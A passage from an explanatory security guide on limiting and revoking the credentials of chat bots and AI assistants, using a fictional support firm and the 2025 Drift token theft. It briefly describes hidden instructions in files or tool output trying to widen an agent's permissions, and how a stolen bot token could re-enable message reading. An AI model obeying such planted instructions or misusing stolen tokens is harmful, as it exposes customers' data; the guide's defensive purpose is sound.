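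End-to-end encryption prevents the service from reading messages, so it can't select the ones a bot needs. Chou and colleagues propose SnoopGuard, a protocol that selects them on the sender's device. Each bot registers a *trigger function*, which tests whether a message is relevant to it. The sender's app encrypts the message's key for the bot only if the message passes, so the bot can't decrypt any others. Each bot shares its own key with the whole group, so it can tell that a member wrote to it but not which one. Members can also use pseudonyms, which let an anti-spam bot tell senders apart without knowing who they are.

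In a test on a desktop computer, sending a message to 50 people and 10 bots took about 10 milliseconds with SnoopGuard added to Messaging Layer Security, a standard for encrypted groups, and about 5 milliseconds with the method that Signal and WhatsApp use for large groups. The work for each message grows with *log n + m*, where *n* is the number of people and *m* the number of bots, so each extra bot adds a similar amount. These times seem short enough for ordinary groups. But a bot whose trigger function always returned 1 would still receive every message, so someone would have to check the functions. Larkfield also can't add SnoopGuard to Slack or Discord on its own.

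Limiting the assistant to mentions is the closest substitute. Staff then have to include the background in their question, but that seems reasonable when the alternative is sending every conversation in the channel to a model provider. Owners shouldn't assume that members would object to broader access if it bothered them, because many may not know the bot has it. *Bot Among Us* (Chou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 374 people who had seen or used bots in messaging services, and only 41.7 per cent correctly identified which messages bots could access.

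### How often bots ask for too much

The best-known count of permissions requested by Discord bots is in *Exploring the Security and Privacy Risks of Chatbots in Messaging Services* (Edu, Mulligan and colleagues, 2022), which draws on 20,915 bots listed on top.gg, a large directory. Of these, 15,525 had working installation links, and 8,521 of those links (54.9 per cent) requested Administrator. Many also requested other permissions, all of which Administrator already includes, which suggests that some developers didn't understand the system. The count covers what developers requested, so server administrators may have granted less. There seems to be no later count of this size for Discord, and the share could have changed considerably since.

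Edu and colleagues also searched the code of 1,643 bots for signs that the program checked a member's permissions before acting, and found none in 949 of them. A server member might be able to get such a bot to do something the member isn't allowed to do. However, the search covered only four patterns, and just 19 of the 718 Python programs matched any of them, so it may well have missed other ways of making the check.

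*Lost in Permissions* (Longo, Verna and colleagues, 2026) gives more recent figures for other kinds of software. The researchers looked at more than 8,000 apps for Microsoft 365, including Teams, and found both a description and a list of permissions for only 1,069. They grouped these by purpose and used three detection methods to find apps whose permissions were unusual for their group. All three methods flagged the same 139 apps, or 13 per cent. Some had more permissions than their purpose seemed to require and some had fewer, so the figure doesn't measure excess alone. Comparing similar apps can still help an administrator. Almost 40 per cent of AI translation apps requested a single permission, so a customer could reasonably ask why others with similar functions requested between 10 and 20.

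Skills for agents such as OpenClaw have the same problem. *SkillScope* (2026) reports excessive privileges in 6,590 of 68,312 skills, or 9.6 per cent. It counts a skill as over-privileged when its actions exceed what the user's current task needs, so the figure can't be compared directly with the Discord count. When the researchers restricted the skills, they took 88.6 per cent fewer excessive actions, and legitimate tasks still worked.

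### Access for one task, and human approval

A credential kept permanently on the host can be stolen at any time. The alternative is to grant access when a task begins and withdraw it when the task ends. Noyan argues for this approach in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, reasoning that an agent can't misuse a credential it doesn't have. Noyan's design caps the permissions for the agent's role, uses a classifier to judge what the current task needs, and forbids certain combinations of permissions.

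*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes two other ways to narrow access. AgenTRIM filters the available tools at each step, and PAuth works out a task's limits from the wording of the request. That wording may be ambiguous, and a manipulated request could produce wider limits than the user intended. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes CapScope, which addresses part of this problem in a coding agent. It sets the limits for the whole task before the agent reads any files or tool output, so an instruction hidden in a file cannot influence them.

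Larkfield's assistant answers questions all day, so issuing a token for each answer would add work, and a thief would still find a usable token at most hours. Temporary access makes more sense for a rare job that needs powerful permissions. If the firm deletes old tickets once a year, the developer could create a token for that afternoon and revoke it in the evening. Whatever issues temporary tokens must have lasting authority, so it shouldn't run on the bot's host.

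Human approval is useful for actions that are hard to undo. The assistant can open a ticket by itself, since an employee can close an unnecessary one in seconds. Before deleting tickets or writing to every customer, it should wait for someone to approve the exact action, including which tickets or what text. An employee who must approve forty requests a day will probably stop reading them, so the firm should require approval for only a few kinds of action.

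### Objections to narrow grants

Owners can't foresee every question people will ask an agent, but they can list the functions needed to answer them, which are fewer and change less, as the procedure shows. An agent can also request access as it goes. Xu simulated 23,448 workflows on Google's services in which a program took the narrowest permission at each step. In at least 98.8 per cent of them, it finished with a minimal grant for the whole workflow. The workflows were artificial and each stayed within one Google API, so agents that combine several companies' services may do worse. Permissions are hardest to list in advance for a personal assistant that reads email, browses the web and manages files. It needs broad permissions, and the owner may gain more by forbidding dangerous combinations, such as reading unknown web pages and sending email in the same task.

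Narrow grants can also cause failures and repeated requests for consent. Longo and colleagues found apps that lacked permissions they needed for their stated purpose. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) cites a study in which leading models inferred the permissions for a task, leaving out necessary ones and including unused or sensitive ones. Granting more therefore doesn't necessarily help, because a grant can include permissions the task doesn't need and still lack some that it does. An owner can find the missing permissions by running each task in a test space and reading the errors.

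Reusing users' decisions can reduce consent prompts. ConLeash, a system for MCP tools described in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), turns each user's decision into a rule and lets later calls go ahead without a prompt if they stay within what the user has already approved. A careless approval then has lasting effects, so users need a way to see and delete their rules. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends judging such systems by wrongful refusals and the burden on users as well as by the attacks they prevent. If Larkfield's assistant made 200 calls a day and a filter wrongly refused 1 per cent, staff and customers would see about two failures a day, and someone would soon want to turn the filter off.

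The third objection, that some platforms offer no narrower grant, is often correct. A Telegram bot token has no scopes, a linked WhatsApp device can open every chat, and Google's domain-wide delegation can't be limited to one department. The tables that Xu examined also have gaps between their permissions, and only Microsoft and Google can fill those gaps. An owner in this position can choose another platform, accept the risk, or enforce a limit outside the platform.

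One such limit is a *proxy*, a program that sits between the bot and the platform and passes on only permitted calls. For Telegram, the proxy would hold the real bot token, and the assistant would hold a credential that worked only at the proxy. Larkfield could set the proxy to allow `sendMessage` to the customers' group and reject everything else. Someone who took over the assistant's program could still post a false notice in the group, but couldn't write to customers privately or change the address to which Telegram sends messages. Customers who messaged the assistant privately would no longer get an answer, so its profile should tell them to use the group. If the support system had no token limited to creating tickets, a proxy would work there too.

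The proxy has to check each call's values as well as the tool's name, since `sendMessage` is harmless in one chat and harmful in another. Agent frameworks may not do this for the developer. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) audits LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which let a developer choose the tools a model can use. It concludes that such frameworks expose tools without authorising each call, and presents a gate called ScopeGate that blocks unauthorised calls. Another system, Progent, compares each call's tool name and values with fixed rules, according to *Trust Is Not a Score*. No model takes part in the comparison, so a hidden instruction can't create an exception. But a permitted call can still be a mistake, for example if it relies on outdated information.

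A proxy also protects only the calls that pass through it. If it runs on the assistant's server, a thief may be able to copy the real token from there and contact Telegram directly. The proxy therefore needs its own host, and the owner should replace the token once the proxy is in place so that older copies stop working. Larkfield would first have to get the Telegram bot back from its former contractor, since any copy of the token he kept would let him bypass the proxy.

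## What revocation stops and who should hold it

Even with the narrowest permissions, a stolen token works until it expires or someone revokes it. How long a thief can use it depends on how the platform handles revocation and how quickly the firm can find someone who can revoke it.

### What the server does when someone revokes a token

*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013), known as RFC 7009, sets out the standard procedure for revoking OAuth tokens. A program sends the token and its own client credentials to the server that issued the token. The server checks the credentials, confirms that it issued the token to that program and invalidates the token. The change should take effect immediately, though it may reach some of the platform's machines slightly later than others.

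Revoking one token doesn't always cancel related ones. If a program revokes a refresh token, a server that can revoke access tokens should also cancel those from the same approval. The standard recommends that servers have this ability but doesn't require it. If the program revokes an access token, the server may leave the refresh token valid, and anyone with that refresh token and the client credentials can then get a new access token. It's safer to revoke the refresh token and then check that the access token has stopped working too.

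A success code from the server doesn't prove that the right token has stopped working. The server returns the same code for a string it doesn't recognise, since that string is already useless. If Larkfield's developer missed the last character when he copied the token, he would get a success code while the real token kept working. After revoking the token, he should test it with a harmless call. If the server answers the revocation request with code 503 (temporarily unavailable), he should assume the token still works and send the request again.

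The procedure is mainly for cleaning up after someone logs out or uninstalls an application, and Lodderstedt and colleagues say that in general it isn't meant as a defence against theft. Only the program that received a token can ask the server to revoke it, so a customer who found Larkfield's document store token in a public repository would have to tell the firm or the store. By contrast, anyone who has a Slack token can revoke it with Slack's `auth.revoke` method.

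### Central checks and self-contained tokens

Some tokens are only references, so the service that receives one has to check with the issuing server what the token allows at every request. Once someone revokes the token, the next request fails.

Other tokens are self-contained. They include their own permissions and expiry time, so the receiving service can check them without contacting the issuer. The issuer can notify the service of revocations, as in Microsoft's continuous access evaluation. Otherwise, the issuer can only keep access tokens short-lived and refuse to renew them.

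Suppose Larkfield's support system issues a one-hour token at 14:00, a thief copies it right away, and the developer revokes it at 14:10. If the system checks tokens centrally, the thief's next request fails, but if the token is self-contained, the thief may be able to open tickets until 15:00, when it expires.

### What can survive

Revoking a bot's token can leave all of the following in place.

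| What survives | Why | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Other tokens | Each is valid independently | Revoking each one |
| A refresh token | The server may cancel only the access token | Revoking the refresh token and replacing the client secret |
| Webhook URLs | Each URL contains its own secret | Deleting the webhook |
| Copied data | It is no longer on the platform | Nothing, though the owner can replace any passwords in it |
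| Scheduled jobs | Another service may run them with its own credential | Cancelling the job and revoking that credential |
| A running process | The program still has its other credentials | Stopping the program or disconnecting its host |
| A bot that can obtain new tokens | It can replace the one that someone revoked | Removing that power first, then revoking the token |

The situation in the last row can occur without an attacker. Developers often write a program to renew its access token whenever a call fails. If someone revokes only the access token, the program may get another within seconds, and the revocation will seem to have had no effect.

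A running process may also keep a connection it opened before the revocation if the platform checks the token only when a connection starts.

Deleting a leaked file is no substitute for revoking the token inside it, because the token usually exists in other places too. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) analysed data that malicious software had collected from 6,943 developer machines and build servers, and found at least 3,760 secrets that still worked. On average, each appeared in about eight places on the same machine.

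### The exposure sum

The time for which a thief can use a stolen token is the sum of three delays:

*X = N + C + R*

*N* is the time until someone notices the theft. *C* is the time it then takes to reach someone with the access to revoke the token and for them to revoke it. *R* is how long the token keeps working after it is revoked. Exposure also ends if the token expires before anyone revokes it, so *X* can never exceed the time the token had left when the thief copied it.

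The table compares a token that lasts 12 hours with one that never expires. In each case, a thief copies the token just after the platform issues it.

| Token | *N* | *C* | *R* | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours, with a central check | 4 hours | 3 hours | 0 | 7 hours |
| 12 hours, self-contained | 4 hours | 3 hours | 5 hours | 12 hours |
| 12 hours, either kind | 3 days | Not needed | 0 | 12 hours, because it expires first |
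| No expiry, with a central check | 4 hours | 3 hours | 0 | 7 hours |
| No expiry, with a central check | 3 days | 3 hours | 0 | 75 hours |
| No expiry, with a central check | 3 days | 14 days | 0 | 17 days |

If the firm reacts the same day, the expiry time makes no difference to a token with a central check. The expiry time matters when nobody notices for days, or when the only person with access is on a two-week holiday, as in the last row. A second person who could revoke the token within three hours would cut that exposure from 17 days to just over three days. If nobody can revoke the token, the exposure continues indefinitely.

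A 12-hour token belongs in the lower half of the table if a thief can renew it with a stolen refresh token and client secret.

The sum measures a thief's opportunity to do damage, but damage doesn't grow steadily with time. A thief with a program ready can copy a large database in minutes.

### The theft from Drift

Drift is a chatbot from the sales software company Salesloft that answers visitors on companies' websites. Many of those companies had connected it to Salesforce, which stores their customer records and support requests, so Drift held OAuth tokens for their Salesforce accounts.

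The attack began months before anyone stole customer data. According to Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*, the attacker got into Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June 2025, downloaded code, added a guest user and set up automated workflows. The guest user and workflows could have remained even if Salesloft had revoked the attacker's first credential. The attacker then entered Drift's systems at Amazon Web Services (AWS) and obtained the tokens for customers' connections.

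*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that from 8 to 18 August, the attacker used the tokens to export large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts, then searched it for passwords, AWS keys and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. On 9 August, the attacker also used tokens from a related product, Drift Email, to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google knew of more than 700 organisations that the campaign might have affected, according to The Hacker News (2025).

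Several companies cut off access, at different times.

| Date in 2025 | Who acted | What they stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 20 August | Salesloft, with Salesforce | Drift's access and refresh tokens for Salesforce |
| 27 August | Salesforce | The connection between Drift and Salesforce |
| 28 August | Google | Drift Email's tokens and Drift's connection to Google Workspace |
| 28 August | Salesforce | Connections from all of Salesloft's products |
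| 5 September | Salesloft | Drift itself |

The two Salesforce entries come from Salesforce's *Security Advisories*. Salesforce, which owns Slack, also cut Drift off from Slack during the investigation. Salesloft replaced the client keys it managed centrally, which invalidated all the affected OAuth tokens. It brought Drift back online on 16 September.

Salesloft initially underestimated the damage, saying that the problem didn't affect customers who hadn't connected Drift to Salesforce. On 28 August, after finding the misuse of Drift Email, Google's investigators advised every Drift customer to treat any token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially stolen. A customer who relied on the first notice could have left an email token valid for eight more days.

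Cloudflare (2025), an internet security company that used Drift, published a timeline detailed enough to apply the exposure sum. The attacker first logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account on 12 August and copied the text of its support cases on the 17th, in just over three minutes. Salesloft revoked the token on the 20th. Salesloft and Salesforce told Cloudflare about the theft on the 23rd, and on the 25th Cloudflare disabled the Drift user account and revoked its client ID and secrets. The attacker had access for about a week, and would have had it for at least three more days if only Cloudflare had been able to end it. The main theft was over before any of the companies acted, so quicker revocation would have helped only if someone had also noticed the attack sooner.

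After Salesloft's central revocation, customers who wanted to keep the Salesforce connection had to approve it again. Some had also connected Drift to other services with API keys, which Salesloft couldn't cancel because it hadn't issued them. These customers had to revoke the old key at each service and create a new one.

The stolen text also contained other credentials. Cloudflare searched its support cases, found 104 of its own API tokens that customers had pasted into them, and replaced them all. *Salesloft’s Drift Integration Security Incident Impacting Some PagerDuty Salesforce Data* (Parekh, 2025) reports that PagerDuty, which sells software for handling incidents, found customers' API keys in the same way and revoked them. Salesloft couldn't have revoked or replaced these credentials because it hadn't issued them.

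Some customers had to discover the problem themselves. Elastic, a search software company, received no notice that the theft affected it. It investigated anyway and found that Drift Email had exposed an Elastic email account.

### Automatic revocation after public leaks

When a token appears in public, automated scanning can sometimes shorten all three delays. GitHub, where developers store and share code, searches public repositories for credentials. According to its *Secret scanning for partners*, GitHub reports each one it finds to the company that issued it, if that company has joined the programme. The issuer then checks the credential and decides whether to revoke it, issue a new one or only contact the owner.

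Issuers handle these reports differently. GitHub says crates.io, which distributes Rust code, automatically disables leaked tokens and the whole process takes a few seconds. Sentry, which makes error-tracking software, emails the owner and leaves revocation to them. Chat platforms have taken part for years. Hutchings (2019) used a leaked Discord token to show how the process works, and both Slack and Discord disable some credentials they find in public.

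An owner may miss the warning. According to GitHub's *Supported secret scanning patterns*, the alerts GitHub sends to issuers don't appear on the repository's security page. If the issuer emails a former employee, the firm may not find out. When credentials work only as a pair, GitHub reports them only if both parts are in the same file.

GitHub has let people other than the owner start the process of revoking a GitHub personal access token. GitHub's *Secret scanning* (2024) announced a trial feature that lets someone who sees an alert about a colleague's leaked token report it to GitHub, which then revokes the token and emails the colleague. GitHub recommends first contacting the colleague if possible, and considering a replacement token so that programs don't stop working.

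Even so, many leaked secrets stay valid for years. GitGuardian found 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub commits in 2025, 34 per cent more than the year before. Of the credentials it had confirmed as valid in 2022, just over 64 per cent still worked in January 2026, down from nearly 70 per cent a year earlier. A companion page, GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl Report 2026* (2026), puts the share still valid at 66 per cent for secrets found in 2023, 70 per cent for 2024 and 77 per cent for 2025.

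These figures come from GitGuardian, which sells secret detection, and they don't cover every leak. GitGuardian followed only credentials that worked when it first tested them, so a token that its issuer disabled within seconds may never have entered the sample. About 46 per cent of critical secrets can't be tested this way, according to its press release (GitGuardian, 2026). The percentages probably describe the leaks that automatic revocation misses better than they describe leaks in general.

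GitHub's search for leaked secrets tends to miss the kinds of credentials AI bots have. GitGuardian counted 1,275,105 leaked secrets for AI services in 2025, an increase of 81 per cent, and says keys from newer providers are more likely to get past GitHub's checks. It also found more than 180 secrets in public OpenClaw workspaces, one of which gave access to all of a healthcare company's internal documentation. Of the incidents it studied inside companies, 28 per cent began outside code repositories, in tools such as Slack, where GitHub's search can't find leaked secrets.

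### Who should be able to stop a bot

GitGuardian thinks organisations leave leaked secrets valid because they fear outages and have no settled process for replacing them. Presumably someone had the access to revoke many of these secrets, but nobody was responsible for doing so. An organisation can avoid this by accepting three premises about who should be able to stop a bot.

People need a way to stop a bot in their own space without its developer's help. They are often the first to see a problem, and the developer may be asleep or dealing with hundreds of other customers. Most chat platforms let administrators remove a bot, but this helps only if an administrator is available and knows they don't need permission. Larkfield should tell the volunteer who runs its Discord server that he can remove the assistant whenever it worries him, even if he turns out to be wrong.

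Removing the bot from one server leaves its token valid everywhere else, so each credential also needs a *revocation owner*, a named person with both the access and the duty to revoke it. Someone without access can only contact a person who has it. Naming a team isn't enough, because without an assigned duty each member may assume that a colleague is dealing with it.

The revocation owner also needs a deputy. If each is unreachable 10 per cent of the time, and their absences are unrelated, both are unreachable at the same time 1 per cent of the time. In a firm of twenty people the figure will be higher, since many staff take the same holidays. The deputy should use a separate account, because a thief who took over a shared account could lock both out.

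The bot must not control the only way to stop it. If Larkfield's procedure were for staff to type "stop" to the assistant, it would work only while the program was running properly, and it would not stop a thief using a copied token from another machine. Staff might also depend on the assistant in less obvious ways. The emergency phone numbers might be in a document that they normally ask the assistant to find, or the only administrative token might be on the assistant's host.

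### Four difficult cases

The administrators of Larkfield's Telegram group can remove the assistant from the group, but only the former contractor can replace its token. Removing the assistant doesn't make up for having no one at the firm who can revoke the token. The firm has to transfer that control before the person who holds it leaves, while they still have a reason to cooperate.

Drift's customers could revoke their API keys even if they couldn't reach Salesloft, because they controlled the accounts that had issued the keys. A customer therefore needs its own revocation owner for every credential it gives a vendor. The platform may also step in. In June 2026, Salesforce's *Security Advisory* (2026) announced that the company had disconnected the Klue Battlecards app from all customers after detecting unusual activity. But a platform can act only on what it detects, and the thief may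 have finished by then.

A thief who takes over the developer's Discord account can read each new token as soon as the firm creates it, and may be able to remove the deputy from the team. The firm therefore has to recover or disable the account before it replaces any tokens. Until then, the volunteer can remove the assistant from the customers' server because he uses his own account, so the firm needs administrators who can act independently even if it has a good deputy. The thief might also pose as the developer and ask colleagues for a token or a shutdown. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, advises people who receive a suspicious email from a colleague to phone that colleague, and the same precaution makes sense here.

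A bot with administrator rights can remove people or change their roles, so if it malfunctions or is hijacked, it might lock out the person trying to stop it. At least one human account has to outrank the bot, and that account's owner should be able to sign in without anything stored on the bot's host. If the bot can also create credentials, as a Telegram manager bot can, the revocation owner has to remove that power before revoking the tokens it created. It would be easier not to give the bot those rights.

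### More people who can shut it down

When more people can stop a bot, there will be more mistakes, and one of those people may be malicious. A broad precaution can also create extra work. When Salesforce disconnected all of Salesloft's products, it cut off the main Salesloft application, where investigators later found no sign of an attack beyond limited reconnaissance. Salesforce Ben, a news site about Salesforce, reports that all the connections except Drift's came back on 7 September, ten days after the disconnection. By then, customers' records in the two systems no longer matched, and Salesloft's staff had to help reconcile them.

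This objection is much stronger against deletion than against suspension. If a new employee suspends Larkfield's assistant by mistake, staff answer questions themselves until someone turns it back on. If the employee deletes the app's registration, the developer has to create a new one and get the app added to every space again. The firm can therefore let many people suspend the bot but allow only the app owner to delete it, and only with a second person's agreement. Microsoft similarly lets an Entra agent's sponsor disable the agent but not turn it back on.

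A rough calculation supports suspending early. Suspension is worthwhile when the chance that an alarm is real, multiplied by the harm that suspension would prevent if it is, exceeds the cost of the interruption. If an afternoon without the assistant costs Larkfield £100, and a thief could do £2,000 of damage in that time, the firm should suspend the assistant whenever the alarm has more than a 5 per cent chance of being real. For a bot that handles payments, the interruption might cost much more, and the firm could let administrators block a single function instead.

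Stopping the program on its server is enough to suspend a bot that is giving wrong answers. If someone has stolen the bot's token, the firm has to revoke it, because the thief can use the token without the firm's server. Both steps are reversible. After revoking a token, the owner can issue a new one, although on some platforms people then have to add the bot to its channels again.

Hostile revocation seems a fairly small danger when the attacker has both a valid token and the client credentials. Lodderstedt and colleagues point out that such an attacker could do much more harm by using the token than by revoking it. The risk from an angry employee with no token is harder to dismiss, because shutting down the bot may be the most damaging thing that person can do. A log of who made each suspension or deletion, when and why, would help the firm find the person responsible. Neither the bot nor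 the people who can suspend it should be able to change the log.

### What to do in an emergency

1. Write down the time and what people have seen, and telephone the revocation owner. If they don't answer within a few minutes, telephone the deputy.
2. Have an administrator remove or restrict the bot wherever it is doing harm, without waiting for the developer.
3. Secure the accounts that can issue new credentials. Then revoke the refresh tokens and replace the client secrets.
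4. Revoke every other credential that the thief may have, starting with those that have the widest reach or open the most sensitive data. Include webhooks and the keys for the model and the tools.
5. Disconnect the bot's host from the network and save the evidence before anyone wipes the host or deletes the app.
6. Try each old credential to confirm that it no longer works.
7. Search everything the thief could have read for passwords and keys, replace them, and tell the people affected.
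8. Restart the bot with new credentials on a clean host.

If the thief is actively using a token, the revocation owner should revoke it before the third step and check again afterwards, in case the thief has obtained another. Nobody should put a new credential on the old host, where the thief may be able to copy it. If the bot has malfunctioned with no sign of theft, the firm can stop after the second step and look for the fault.

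Cloudflare worked in much the same order. It cut off Drift first and then replaced the credentials of other services connected to Salesforce. From 26 to 29 August, it reconnected those services with new secrets while it searched the stolen text. It told affected customers on 2 September.

Revocation shouldn't wait until evidence has been collected, because revoking a token usually leaves the platform's logs intact. In the Drift theft, the attacker deleted the export jobs but couldn't delete the logs, and Cloudflare reconstructed the attack from what remained. Evidence is more likely to disappear when someone deletes an app, reinstalls it or wipes a server. Switching a server off erases its memory, which may show what the thief was running, so it's better to disconnect the server from the network and leave it on.

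Telegram discards undelivered messages after 24 hours, and many services keep their logs for only a limited time, so someone should export these records the same day. If a Slack bot isn't actively doing harm, the administrator should save its scopes and channel list before removing it. The notes should identify each token by its type and last few characters, because a full copy would be another secret to protect if the revocation failed.

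## Building and testing the inventory

In an emergency, the revocation owner has no time to search for the bot's credentials, so the firm needs an accurate list beforehand. Larkfield's assistant has eight credentials in one file on its server, but the file leaves out the Slack and Discord client secrets and the server login.

### Searching from both ends

An owner can build the inventory in five steps:

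1. List every app, token and authorisation that the chat platforms and other services show.
2. List every secret on the host, in the code and on developers' computers.
3. Match the two lists and investigate anything that appears on only one.
4. Write a row for each credential.
5. Check each row against the live credential.

If possible, different people should do the first two steps, so that one person's assumptions don't shape both lists.

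The platform search starts with the administration pages for each space. For a company with many Slack workspaces, Slack has methods that list the apps and outside MCP servers the organisation has approved, as well as the apps' logs. Slack also publishes sample scripts that list each app's collaborators and scopes.

The scope script may miss an app's bot scopes. It looks for them under `settings.bot_scopes` in the manifest, but the sample manifest in Slack's OAuth guide has them under `oauth_config.scopes`. If the script finds nothing, it prints "N/A", so an app with a dozen scopes could appear to have none. The script doesn't check for user scopes.

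Telegram doesn't appear to have a method for listing a bot's groups, but it sends the bot's program a `my_chat_member` update when the bot's status in a chat changes. The program can build a list by saving these updates, though the list won't include groups the bot joined before the program started saving updates.

The search should also cover the accounts with the model provider, the connected tools and the hosting company. Audit logs can reveal a credential that nobody remembers creating, and card statements can reveal a model-provider account that someone opened for a trial.

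On the host, the developer should check configuration files, environment settings, scheduled jobs and backups. Slack recommends an `.env` file for secrets during development and a secrets manager in production, so if a bot has been through both stages, copies of its secrets may remain in each place. The developer should also check the code's version history, because a token deleted from the current version remains in older ones.

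The developer can search for Slack tokens by their prefixes and for Telegram tokens by looking for a number followed by a colon and a long string. GitGuardian's *Telegram Bot Token* reports 522 Telegram tokens per million commits. The bot owner's Telegram account may also contain a copy. When an owner revokes a token, BotFather replies with the new one, according to *Token change for Telegram API*, a help page from Chat2Desk, which sells customer messaging software.

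### Matching the lists

Each mismatch between the two lists needs an explanation.

| Mismatch | Possible explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| An app on the platform with no credential on the host | The bot runs elsewhere, or nobody uses it | Find the program, or suspend the app and see who complains |
| A credential on the host with no known app | Someone removed the app, or it belongs to a personal account | Identify the credential, then transfer or revoke it |
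| A token with more scopes than the app's settings show | The token kept scopes from an earlier approval | Revoke the token and issue a new one |
| Recent use that no known program explains | The bot has a second host, or someone stole the credential | Treat it as a possible theft |

Suppose Larkfield's search finds three mismatches. The Slack app's settings list an incoming webhook that isn't in the credentials file, and the developer finds its URL in an old script that posts outage notices in #support. The document store still lists the head of support's approval, which she withdraws because the assistant now uses a service account. The server also has a token for a Telegram bot that doesn't appear in any current employee's BotFather account, because the former contractor still owns the bot.

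### What to record

The inventory should contain a reference to each secret but never the secret itself. The reference could be the name of an entry in a secrets manager, or the token's type and last four characters. For a Telegram token, the number before the colon is enough, because it is the bot's ID. A developer who needs to know whether two files contain the same token can compare hashes of the two copies without putting the token in the inventory.

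| Column | Why it is needed |
|---|---|
| Credential | People can find the secret without seeing it |
| Acting identity | An investigator knows which name to look for in the logs |
| Effective authority | The owner can judge what a thief could do |
| Reach | The owner can see how many spaces and accounts a theft would affect |
| Expiry | The firm knows when access would end if nobody acted |
| Storage place | The developer knows where to put a replacement and look for copies |
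| Who can issue it | The firm knows who can restore service, or undo a revocation |
| Who can revoke it from the app's side | This person can usually end it everywhere |
| Who can revoke it from the space's side | This person can act without the developer |
| Revocation owner | Staff know whom to telephone first |
| Deputy | Staff know whom to telephone next |
| Date last tested | Readers know how far to trust the row |

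### Larkfield's completed register

The register below lists the assistant's reduced permissions and includes the webhook that the search found. It is in two parts because its twelve columns don't fit comfortably on one page.

| No. | Credential | Acts as | Effective authority | Reach | Expiry | Stored in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Slack bot token | The assistant | Reading mentions and posting in #support | One workspace | None | Credentials file |
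| 2 | Slack signing secret | Slack | Sending forged questions to the program | The program | None | Credentials file and app settings |
| 3 | Slack client secret | The Slack app | Getting tokens, with a valid code | The app's installations | None | App settings |
| 4 | Slack webhook | The Slack app | Posting in #support | One channel | None | Script on the server |
| 5 | Discord bot token | The assistant | Posting in #help and changing some app settings | One server | None | Credentials file |
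| 6 | Discord client secret | The developer | Reading his profile, email address and server list | His Discord account | None | App settings |
| 7 | Telegram bot token | The assistant | Every Bot API method | One group and all its private chats | None | Credentials file and the contractor's BotFather chat |
| 8 | Telegram request secret | Telegram | Sending forged messages to the program | The program | None | Credentials file |
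| 9 | Model key | Larkfield | Model requests, up to £100 a month | One project | None | Credentials file |
| 10 | Document store token | A service account | Reading help articles | One folder | 90 days | Credentials file |
| 11 | Ticket token and its refresh token | A service account | Creating tickets | The support system | One hour, renewable | Credentials file |
| 12 | Server login | The server's administrator | Reading and changing everything on the server | The nine credentials stored there | None | The developer's laptop |

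At Larkfield, the people who can issue each credential can also revoke it from the app's side, so the second part combines those columns. For the model, tools and server, "app's side" means the account with the service provider.

| No. | Who can issue or revoke it from the app's side | Who can revoke it from the space's side | Revocation owner | Deputy | Last tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Developer | Office manager, by removing the app | Developer | Office manager | 23 November 2026 |
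| 2 | Developer | Nobody | Developer | None | Not yet |
| 3 | Developer | Nobody | Developer | None | Not yet |
| 4 | Developer | Office manager, by removing the app | Developer | Office manager | Not yet |
| 5 | Developer | Nobody, though the volunteer can remove the bot | Developer | None | 23 November 2026 |
| 6 | Developer | Nobody | Developer | None | Not yet |
| 7 | Former contractor | Nobody, though group administrators can remove the bot | None | None | 23 November 2026 |
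| 8 | Developer, using the bot token | Nobody | Developer | None | Not yet |
| 9 | Developer or office manager | Nobody | Developer | Office manager | Not yet |
| 10 | Head of support or office manager | Nobody | Head of support | Office manager | Not yet |
| 11 | Head of support or office manager | Nobody | Head of support | Office manager | Not yet |
| 12 | Developer | Nobody | Developer | None | Not yet |

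A space administrator can revoke only two of the twelve credentials without help, the Slack bot token and the webhook. Only the developer can revoke six of the others, and only the former contractor can revoke the Telegram bot token. The contractor could also replace the Telegram request secret, but the firm can't count on him to do it.

Ten of the credentials never expire. The ticket token lasts only an hour, but someone who copied the credentials file could renew it with the refresh token.

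The Telegram bot should come first, because nobody at Larkfield can revoke its token. A Telegram bot has only one owner, so revocation will still depend on one person after the contractor transfers the bot to the office manager. But she works at the firm and has a duty to act.

Three changes would cover the developer's six rows. Adding a second collaborator to the Slack app would cover rows 2 and 3, moving the Discord app to a team with a second member would cover rows 5 and 6, and giving a second person a separate login to the server would cover rows 8 and 12. The firm can wait to set expiry dates until it has made these changes, because the person who renews or replaces a token may be absent.

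### Checking a row with harmless queries

The platforms have queries that identify a credential without posting or changing anything. Slack's *auth.test method* describes one that needs no scope, and Discord's *Application Resource* and *User Resource* describe similar queries for bot tokens.

| Credential | Query | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Slack bot or user token | `auth.test` | The workspace and account, with the token's scopes in the response header |
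| Discord bot token | `GET /applications/@me` | The app's owner or team, approximate number of servers, intents and default permissions |
| Discord bot token | `GET /users/@me/guilds` | Each server the bot has joined, with its permission total there |
| Discord user token | `GET /oauth2/@me` | The token's scopes and expiry time |
| Telegram bot token | `getMe` | The bot's name, its privacy setting and whether it can manage other bots |
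| Telegram bot token | `getWebhookInfo` | The web address that receives the bot's messages |

The developer should run these queries on the bot's host and compare the results with the register. On Slack, the response for a bot token includes a `bot_id`, which helps identify an unlabelled string. On Discord, each request lists at most 200 servers, so a bot in more than 200 needs several requests. Telegram's queries include the token in the URL, so running one in a browser would leave the token in the browser's history.

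For Larkfield's Discord bot, the number of servers should be 1, and the app's flags should no longer include 524288, the value for Message Content in a small app. Turning off that intent gives only limited protection, because the address that returns the app's details also accepts changes from anyone with the bot token, including changes to privileged intents for smaller apps. A thief could apparently turn Message Content back on and read what customers write in #help. The thief could also change the web address to which Discord sends slash commands. Row 5 therefore includes changing app settings.

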